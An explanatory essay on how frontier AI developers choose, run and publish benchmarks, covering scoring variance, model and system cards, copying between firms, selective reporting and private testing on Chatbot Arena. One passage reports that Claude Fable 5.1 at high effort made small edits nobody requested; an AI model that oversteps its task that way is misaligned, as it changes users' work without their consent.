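# How leading AI developers' choice of benchmarks shapes what the industry measures

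## What developers publish when they release a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new language model, it usually publishes the model's scores on a range of benchmarks, often beside the scores of competing models. The company chooses most of these benchmarks itself. Customers use the scores to choose a model, journalists to rank the companies, and researchers and governments to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

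Critics of this arrangement argue that the rest of the industry copies a few leading companies, so properties that the usual tests don't cover go unmeasured. Others see little copying and think each company reports the tests on which its own model does well. Defenders of shared tests point out that nobody can compare two models that have no test in common. To decide between these views, a reader needs to know what a published score is, where it appears and what developers leave unpublished.

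The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which build models at or near the most capable level of the day. Before a release, they run evaluations, a term that covers any systematic test of a model, including benchmarks, expert probing and trials with human participants.

### How a benchmark score is made

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is one of the simplest benchmarks. A tester still has to make several decisions to run it, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, explains in its newsletter. The tester writes a prompt, the text around each question that tells the model how to answer, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Software then extracts the chosen letter from each response and checks it against the answer key. The score is the share of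 correct answers, usually averaged over several runs.

Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it varied both settings on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%. These differences were not statistically significant because the test is small. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of more than five points either way. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

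Settings matter much more when the model works as an agent, taking a long series of actions to finish a task. The tester must then supply a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes its commands to a computer. The tester must also build the environment in which the agent works, which can fail. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with infrastructure. Scoring is also harder. The tester can run software tests on code, but a second language model often grades written reports.

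The table below shows how much such choices have changed scores, with examples from Epoch AI and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards.

| What differed | Benchmark and model | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified; GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi | Epoch AI |
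| Tools | Chartography (reading specialist charts); Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% without tools, 86.2% with them | Anthropic |
| Form of the documents | OfficeQA Pro (questions on US Treasury bulletins); Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 67.1% from extracted text in Anthropic's run, 57.9% from page images in Databricks's run | Anthropic |
| Model acting as grader | DRACO (research reports); several models | 10 to 25 points, with the ranking of systems unchanged | Anthropic, citing the DRACO paper |
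| Software connection to the model | tau-bench (serving a simulated customer); a MiniMax model | 23 points | Epoch AI, citing MiniMax |

More computation does not always improve a model's score. Developers let users set a model's "effort", roughly how long it reasons before it answers. On FrontierCode, which grades whether a software project could accept a model's changes without revision, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it made small, unrequested edits, which count as failures under the grading rules.

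Outside testers also may not reach the model they mean to test. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5. They could not readily tell whether an answer came from the new model or a lesser one under the same name.

Epoch AI found no sign that developers inflate their published scores on GPQA Diamond, despite the room they have for adjustment. It took one leading model from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025, and compared the published score with the score from its own run. GPT-5's published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%, a gap of about half a standard error. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, but none of the eight gaps was statistically significant. With standard errors of two to three points, the comparison would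 miss any inflation smaller than about four points. It does rule out gross exaggeration on this benchmark, so the choice of tests and settings is the more serious concern.

### Benchmarks that recur

A handful of names come up constantly in arguments over what developers report:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.
- GPQA Diamond: the 198 science questions described above, pitched at graduate level.
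- AIME: problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, meant to be hard even for specialists.
- BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering: questions about people from different social groups, which show whether a model falls back on stereotypes.
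- Cybench: hacking exercises taken from security competitions.

Some of these benchmarks are now saturated, meaning the top models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Developers then tend to switch to other benchmarks. The capabilities section of the Fable 5.1 card has no results for GPQA Diamond, AIME or SWE-bench Verified, and it includes MMLU only as Global MMLU, a version in 42 languages.

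### The announcement, the model card and the system card

A developer may publish its results in up to three documents, as with the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

Most people see only the blog post or press release that announces a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the model has achieved, then covers performance and efficiency, and discusses safety and alignment near the end. Its comparison table has 15 lines of scores, and one of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of them, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Several lines have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's newest model. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable scored 49.1% and Carbon 41.1%, Fable ran at the "Xhigh" effort setting and Carbon at medium. These differences don't make the figures false, but they mean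 the table doesn't compare the models under equal conditions.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a short document to accompany any trained model. It would state what the model was for and how its developers had tested it. It would also report results separately by group, such as age or skin type, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some people. Their worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments, each built for one narrow task.

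Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that that template fits general-purpose models poorly. It has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated place for safety tests, and it does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and metric. They designed a replacement and tried it on existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they left the metric blank for six of eleven benchmarks and had no safety results to enter.

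The third document, the system card, deals mainly with safety. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and these cards have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages, and the capability scores begin only after about 165. The earlier pages cover catastrophic risks, cyberattack, harmful requests, the safety of agents, the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and its possible welfare. The Fable 5.2 card covers much the same ground, judging by the walkthrough in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

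Developers do not agree on what such a document is for. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards and supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. Some cards consisted largely of capability benchmarks, while others gave far more space to safety or to the decision to release. The number of numerical tests ranged from a handful to dozens. Cards can also change after publication. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the reported effort setting at which that model had done best on one benchmark.

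### From internal tests to rivals' tables

Much confusion comes from treating everything a developer tests, everything it reports and everything it advertises as one body of results.

Internal testing is the largest part of model evaluation and the hardest for outsiders to see. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 card. Many of its life-science tests are not public, and it evaluates different versions of a model during training, including one without safeguards. Outsiders learn about this work only if the company decides to describe it. The safety fields that Dhar and colleagues left empty for Qwen3-4B-Base therefore show only that they found no reported results, and Alibaba may still have run the tests.

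In the capabilities section of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported results on about 35 benchmarks. Cursor, a maker of coding software, ran one of them, its own benchmark, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran two others. Tests run by someone other than the developer are called third-party evaluations. But Anthropic still decided which results to include, so third-party testing does not guarantee that the benchmarks were chosen independently.

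The two can also mix in subtler ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that it drafted a summary for the system card, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR then approved the final wording.

Only a fraction of the results in a model card reach the headline table. The summary table in the Fable 5.1 card lists 13 of the roughly 35 benchmarks. The first is SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, on which the model scored 81.2%, up from its predecessor's 80%. According to Vellum, a software company that went through the public announcement's table line by line, the first entry there was Terminal-Bench-Science, on which the score had risen from 24.7% to 52.6%. The card includes both results, but someone who read only the top of the announcement would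 have come away with a much stronger impression of progress than the first line of the card's table gives.

The leader's own results table is a poor guide to which benchmarks its rivals go on to report. In the card's summary table, the column for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is blank on 6 of 14 lines. Where a figure appears, Anthropic may have taken it from OpenAI's documents or from a public leaderboard. The model's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, for example, came from the leaderboard, so its presence does not show that OpenAI had adopted the test. To find out whether a benchmark has spread, readers need to check the documents of the companies said to have adopted it.

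Two developers can both report a score on Humanity's Last Exam but measure different things, because the test can be run with or without tools. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with web search and the ability to run code.

### What would count as a norm, or as a gap

A benchmark is a de facto norm when developers are expected to report it although no law or contract requires them to. Most frontier developers report such a benchmark in their own documents, release after release, and if one leaves it out, critics or customers notice, or the developer feels bound to explain. If companies drop a test and nobody remarks on it, it was not a norm, however many tables it once appeared in. A test might be a norm for system cards but not for headline tables, so the evidence has to come from the kind of document in question.

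Showing that a leading developer created the norm takes more evidence, since several companies may adopt a new benchmark around the same time simply because it is good and has just come out. The leader must have reported the benchmark first, the others must have followed, and the leader's example must explain the timing better than the benchmark's publication does.

A coverage gap is an important property of models that few or no developers report on. Anyone who claims there is a gap has to give independent grounds for why the property matters, such as documented harm to users or a legal duty, and then search whole cards, including the safety sections. For example, the summary table in the Fable 5.1 card has no line for social bias, but the card has a section on BBQ, which tests for it. There is no gap if most developers report on a property, even if each uses a different test. Dropping GPQA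 Diamond from a card also creates no gap if harder tests of scientific reasoning have replaced it.

A published score can also make a property look measured when it is not, if the test has low construct validity, meaning that it does a poor job of measuring the property it is said to measure. Conversely, a property may have been measured even if no public document reports it, and only the developers' internal records could confirm that it was not.

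## The case that leading developers set the norm and narrow it

The view that a few companies decide what the whole industry measures rests on each developer's incentives when it picks the tests for its next release, given what its rivals have already published. It does not require any company to intend that result.

### How one company's test becomes everyone's

Suppose the company with the most capable model announces a new version and reports 70% on a coding benchmark that few people have heard of. A second company then releases a model and has to persuade customers that it is as good as the leader's, or nearly as good for less money. The simplest way is to run the same benchmark and print the two scores side by side. The leader has less reason to run a benchmark that a competitor chose, because customers already know the leader's model. Other developers are therefore under much less pressure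 to report a benchmark that only a minor developer uses.

If the second company doesn't publish a score, the leader or an outside tester may do so instead. They can often run the company's model themselves, at settings it would not have chosen, so the company has good reason to publish its own score first.

Once leading developers have reported a benchmark in a few rounds of announcements, readers look for it in every new one. Journalists build their comparisons around it and wonder what a company is hiding when the score is missing, even if its engineers had a good reason to skip the test. Developers now report the score partly to avoid having to explain why they left it out.

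Developers also start to train for the benchmark. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a milder and a more severe form of this. In the milder form, developers use their knowledge of how the test works to optimise the model. In the more severe form, the test's questions enter the training data and the model can memorise the answers. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people aim at it. Training towards a test also takes engineers' time and computing power, which leaves less for properties that developers don't report.

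The norm narrows what developers report by discouraging tests that no rival uses. For example, a team might want to publish how well its model answers medical questions from people who write in broken English. If the model scores 64% and no rival has published a figure, readers cannot tell whether 64% is good, and the marketing department has no comparison to print. A manager could reasonably move the engineers to other work. The next company's team then has no figure to compare against either, and the ability goes unreported even if every developer agrees that it matters.

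The last step of this argument is the weakest. A developer can always compare a new model with its own previous one, so a test without rivals' scores is still useful inside the company. The lack of rivals' scores is a good reason to leave the results unpublished, but a much poorer reason never to run the test.

### Why organisations in one field grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described a similar pattern in other industries, in a paper on why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called the tendency institutional isomorphism and traced it to three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and others an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because organisations that don't know what works copy others. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with similar training move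 between employers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

One of their cases, retold in Harrison's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (2024), was WNET, New York's public television station. The station had lost government money and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

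Counterparts are easy to find among AI developers. Governments and large customers can ask for particular results. A company unsure how to show the worth of a general-purpose model can copy the leader's benchmark table, and researchers who change employers can bring familiar tests along. Baack and colleagues draw the connection themselves, writing that benchmarks rank models and that the pressure to rank well pushes developers towards the same metrics, sometimes as far as isomorphism. But they offer this as background and do not test it.

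The theory also applies only under certain conditions, which Powell (2023) summarised in the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce and strongly rewards performance, competition alone will make organisations in the same niche grow alike. Copying becomes a possible explanation where competition is less severe, the field has a settled structure and success is ambiguous or hard to predict. Frontier AI fits this description only in part. Success is ambiguous because nobody agrees on what makes one general-purpose model better than another, but competition is also intense. Two developers could choose the same tests because each asked what customers wanted to know. Similar benchmark tables are therefore evidence of imitation only if the timing also supports it.

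Powell also asks when organisations look to a leader and when they look to their peers. This matters for benchmarks because, if mid-sized developers mostly look to each other, a norm can form without the leaders having set it.

### How a worse test can outlast a better one

Isomorphism explains why developers might choose the same tests, but not why they would keep using a poor one. One possible reason comes from the economics of path dependence, the study of how early events constrain later choices. The article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more valuable to the next railway as more connecting railways use it, whatever its technical merits.

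*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this. Customers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, X and Y. Half naturally prefer X and half prefer Y, but everyone also values a technology more the more people have already adopted it. A customer who prefers X by an amount *d* and values each earlier adopter at *r* will still choose Y once it leads by more than *d*/*r* adopters. From then on, both kinds of customer choose Y, so its lead keeps growing.

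In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, customers arrive in random order, so the lead drifts back and forth until it crosses one threshold or the other. The market is certain to lock in to one technology eventually, and the order of arrival influences which one. The winner may not be the more efficient one, and Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result.

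Expectations can make lock-in worse, because people choose based partly on what they expect later arrivals to choose. This part of the theory applies most directly to leading developers, because if everyone expects the industry to follow the leader, one announcement may be enough to start lock-in before any rival has published a score.

Benchmarks are easier to change than railway gauges, though, because a developer chooses its tests again with every release, while a railway can rarely afford to replace its track. The 11 developers that Baack and colleagues followed released 139 models in 2025, an average of more than 12 each. These frequent chances to switch should make any lock-in weaker than in Arthur's model.

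### An illustration with two tests

In an example with invented numbers, eight developers each have room for one test in their headline table. A test's worth to a developer is its information value, meaning how much readers learn from its score, plus 1 for each rival already reporting it. The old test, A, has an information value of 1, and the new test, B, has a value of 3, perhaps because it covers a property that A misses. Nobody reports B yet.

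| Rivals already reporting A | What A is worth to a newcomer | What B is worth | Newcomer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | A |

Once more than two rivals report A, every newcomer picks A, which makes it more attractive to the next. When all eight developers report A, each gets 1 + 7 = 8. If they all reported B, each would get 3 + 7 = 10. But a developer that switched alone would drop from 8 to 3, so none of them switches.

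Saturation can lead developers to leave A. Once A no longer separates the leading models, it loses both its own value and the extra 1 per rival, so B is the better choice even for a developer acting alone. Developers switch because the extra 1 per rival disappears. If A lost only its own value, it would still be worth 7 to each developer, and they would all stay.

However, saturation doesn't steer anyone towards B in particular. If the leader first reports a harder version of A, the process can start again around that version, and the property that only B measures stays out of the tables. Something like this happened with MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice test. Other researchers extended it into MMLU-Pro, which has more wrong answers per question and more questions that require reasoning. Baack and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro was the fourth most popular benchmark in 2025 announcements.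 It is harder than MMLU, but it is still a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects.

A joint switch also works, and three of the eight developers are enough to start it. If only two move to B, each gets 4, while the six who stay get 6 from A and would get only 5 by joining B, so they stay. If three move, each gets 5. The other five now get 5 from A and would get 6 from B, so they follow, and everyone ends up with 10. But the first three have to accept a drop from 8 to 5 until the others follow, and every developer would rather be in the group that follows.

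A legal requirement to report B removes this problem, since no developer has to go first. But a law would be just as binding if it required a bad test. If legislators picked a test with an information value of zero, each developer would get 7 from it, less than the 8 it got with A.

The example so far counts all rivals equally, so it cannot show why leaders matter. Suppose instead that a match with the leader's score is worth 5 and a match with anyone else's is worth 1. A newcomer then picks A as soon as the leader alone reports it, because A is worth 6 and B only 3. But the leader can also undo the norm. If all eight report A and the leader moves to B, each of the other seven gets 7 from A and would get 8 from B, so they follow. The leader's own value falls from 8 to 3 until they do. If leaders do have this much influence, a single leading developer could close a coverage gap by switching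 benchmarks, though it would be worse off until the others followed.

Real developers can usually keep an old test and add a new one instead of choosing between A and B, because a system card has room for dozens of benchmarks, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 shows. The pressure to choose A should therefore be strongest in headline tables, where space is short, and weak in a long system card. The example also assumes that a comparison with a rival's score is always worth having, but a developer that expects to lose the comparison may well prefer a test on which no rival has a score.

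### What happened in academic research

Researchers had complained for years about the influence of a few popular tests before companies began announcing chatbots with tables of scores. Their evidence is about academic papers, so it applies to developers only by analogy, but it is much more detailed than any evidence about companies available at the time.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), the best-known complaint, argues that strong results on two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability cannot support claims about understanding language or images in general. The benchmarks are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, together with its successor SuperGLUE. Neither had a systematic basis for its contents. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas,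 received 30 proposals and narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States and 1% from China.

They also describe how popular tests redirect a field. In the 1960s AI researchers concentrated on chess, and therefore on the search methods that won games, at the expense of other problems and approaches. Sponsors have sometimes deliberately used this effect. Between 1993 and 1998 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. Companies have also used popular benchmarks for publicity. In January 2021 Microsoft presented a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE as a milestone on the way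 to general AI.

These cases make it plausible that a popular test can shape what people build. They don't show how often that happens, because Raji and colleagues chose them to support the argument of a position paper. The face-recognition case is also some evidence against narrowing, since the sponsor used a shared test to attract work to a problem it thought researchers were neglecting.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured the concentration directly. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used, and studied 133 research tasks, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis, between 2015 and 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income:

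G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here *xᵢ* is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of uses. After a correction for small samples, G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For example, five datasets used 1, 1, 2, 5 and 11 times have a corrected G of 0.60, which was also the median across tasks by 2020. Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 in five years, after adjusting for the size and age of each task.

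Researchers had new and more specific datasets available, like test B in the illustration, but used them less. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use originated in that task, yet researchers used datasets borrowed from other tasks 57.8% of the time. Ownership was even more concentrated. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Koch and colleagues suspect a "Matthew effect", in which success brings more success, because researchers gain credibility by competing on a well-known dataset even when a less famous one would suit their problem better.

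*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), a second study of the same catalogue, also found heavy concentration. As many papers used the top 10% of language datasets as used all the others combined. In computer vision, the top 5% matched the rest. Use was less concentrated among datasets with first results in 2018, where the equivalent shares were 22% for language and 21% for vision. Older datasets may have gained from their early popularity, as path dependence would suggest, but they had also had more time to come into use.

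These findings may not fully apply to companies. The rise in concentration that Koch and colleagues found was clearly smaller in language research, the field closest to today's models, and whether there was a rise at all depended on the statistical model. Language researchers also borrowed less, with a median of 27.4%. The twelve institutions had influence because they created datasets, whereas the argument about leading developers concerns the tests they report, which other people often wrote. Koch and colleagues also regard some concentration as healthy, because a field has to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is any good.

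In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. Developers kept citing the benchmark, and Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in that year's announcements came after the criticism. This is consistent with developers reporting a test because readers expect it. But the benchmark had only appeared early that year and its use was still spreading, so many of the mentions would have fallen in the second half of 2025 anyway.

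### What would confirm or refute the view

If leading developers set the norm, different companies' headline tables should share many tests, and more than their longer model cards would suggest, because the pressure to match is greatest where the public looks. But Baack and colleagues found that 63.2% of the benchmarks in 2025 announcements were each mentioned by only one developer. Given that finding, the view can be right only if readers give most weight to the few widely shared tests.

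If leading developers set the norm, other developers should also adopt tests soon after the leaders do and drop them after the leaders do. Equally good benchmarks that no leader reports should spread more slowly or not at all. Evidence that smaller companies adopt tests before the leaders, or that everyone adopts them within weeks of publication, would count against this view.

The claim that leading developers narrow what the industry measures needs its own evidence, because a shared set of tests could still cover everything important. If the claim is correct, the replacement for a saturated benchmark should measure much the same property, and properties missing from the old results tables should also be missing from the new ones. If developers regularly added tests of neglected properties when they replaced old benchmarks, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

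Persistent gaps could still have another cause, such as the cost of a test or the embarrassment of a poor score. One check is to look at developers with little commercial reason to match the leaders, such as non-profit research institutes. If they leave out the same properties, imitation of the leaders is probably not the reason. Stronger evidence would come from cases where a leading developer starts to report on a neglected property for which a sound test already exists. If leading developers set the norm, rivals should follow within a few releases. If rivals repeatedly fail to do so, the leaders' example has much less influence than the argument requires.

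## The case that each developer picks the tests that suit it

On this second view, there is hardly any norm to explain, because a developer that expects to lose a comparison on the leader's tests can report different ones. Before a release, a company has results on dozens of benchmarks and room for perhaps fifteen in its announcement. It reports only those on which the new model beats its competitors, and chooses again for the next release. *GardenBench* (2026), which proposes a small daily test of language models, describes this as the conventional way to present a new model.

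This complaint goes back to at least July 2024, when the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan suspected, but could not show, that GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the missing four. OpenAI also reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, from a version of the test in which the model reasoned step by step. It scored 87.2% with the method used for the other models in the same comparison. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old GPT-4 scores, although OpenAI had since released better versions of GPT-4.

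### How much selection can add

A developer can make its model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two developers have equally good models whose scores on 20 independent benchmarks differ only by chance. The difference on each benchmark is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. One developer then publishes only the five benchmarks on which its model compares best.

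The lead that readers will see is the average of the five most favourable of the 20 differences. For 20 draws from a normal distribution, the top five lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. These average about 1.2, and with a standard deviation of 2 points, that gives an apparent lead of 2.4 points. The same method gives the lead for other numbers of published benchmarks, and for a rival that is really one point better on every test.

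| Benchmarks published, out of 20 | Average lead if the models are equally good | Average lead if the rival is one point better |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Best 5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Best 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best 15 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| All 20 | 0 | −1.0 |

A reader who assumes that the developer fixed its five benchmarks in advance will give its 2.4-point lead far too much weight. On that assumption, the average of five such differences has a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.9 points. The lead is 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size less than 1% of the time. The other developer can also publish its own five best comparisons, so each company can print an accurate table in which it leads by 2.4 points.

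Real benchmarks are not independent, because a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on others. If half the variance in the differences came from a factor common to all 20 benchmarks, the apparent lead would shrink to 1.7 points. But real models also differ by more than chance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall capability of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks. Several Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. The lead from selection grows in proportion to the spread, so a standard deviation of 5 points would produce a lead of about 6. A lead that comes from specialisation is real on the published tests, but it is poor evidence of how the model would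 do on the others.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also keep the benchmark fixed and select among versions of its model. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

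In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models under anonymous names and then published a score only for the one they preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the investigation because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than proprietary ones.

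*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted these versions by collecting 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them, a method it acknowledges is approximate. It attributed 27 versions to Meta, all from the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The paper found no versions from academic laboratories. Its conference abstract, which no longer names Meta, adds that the developer with 27 versions entered the public leaderboard in second place.

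Meta's public entry was itself a version customised to appeal to human voters, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had denied reports that it artificially raised its scores.

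How much private testing helps is in dispute. The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one of them, just as a model's scores on its best five benchmarks are higher than on a typical five. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points, although their summary of the same simulation gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

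Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. By its own analysis, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and the gain would fade as new votes came in. It also said the difference between the two identical copies was noise because their error margins overlapped.

The point about noise does not answer the criticism, because a developer that keeps the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The point about new votes is much stronger, because votes cast after the developer has chosen a version are unbiased and pull a lucky score back towards its true level. If the versions really differ, the advantage lasts, but then the developer has found a version that Arena's visitors prefer. Arena considers that a service to everyone, which is true only if visitors' preferences are a good guide to a model's other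 qualities.

Singh and colleagues give some reason to doubt that higher Arena scores reflect general improvement. They trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, then compared each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Developers also had uneven access to Arena data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

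Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the experiment showed nothing about live voting. Singh and colleagues had defended using ArenaHard as a substitute by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained towards the test. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can raise a model's score on a related test, but not how much it would raise the model's rank on Arena itself.

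The two sides also disagreed about favouritism. Singh and colleagues thought only some developers knew they could test privately. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could use the policy, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. By spring 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests in all.

Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms, as its rules of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, show:

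| What Singh and colleagues proposed | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no retractions | Developers receive the results of anonymous tests privately and may withdraw a model early |
| Cap the number of private versions, for example at three at once | Any developer may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| List every model that Arena retires | Arena keeps a public list |
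| Choose models for contests so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Chances are typically equal, but new and leading models may appear more often |

Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. This deals with lucky scores, but developers can still choose among versions that really differ, and readers don't learn how many versions each developer tried.

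In September 2025, Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore potential customers, which gives it a reason not to upset them.

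### Tests that disappeared between releases

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and reported a large improvement on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a very long text. With eight passages hidden among a million tokens (words or parts of words), Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for the company's earlier Sonnet 4.5, according to Elets News Network's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 with Improved Long-Context* (2026). Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, reports better results than Opus 4.6 "across a range of benchmarks" but does not mention MRCR.

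Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% on the million-token version of MRCR, down from 78.3% for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of the card. With 256,000 tokens, the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz suggested that Opus 4.6 had done so well because it reasoned at a length that Opus 4.7 does not allow.

Anthropic said it had been phasing MRCR out. It argued that the test uses many distractors to trick the model, which isn't how people use long documents, and that another test, GraphWalks, is a better guide. It had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The criticism of MRCR may well be right, but it applied equally in February, when Anthropic advertised a good score on the test. Still, Anthropic did publish the poor results in the Opus 4.7 system card, so anyone who read the card could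 see what the announcement had left out.

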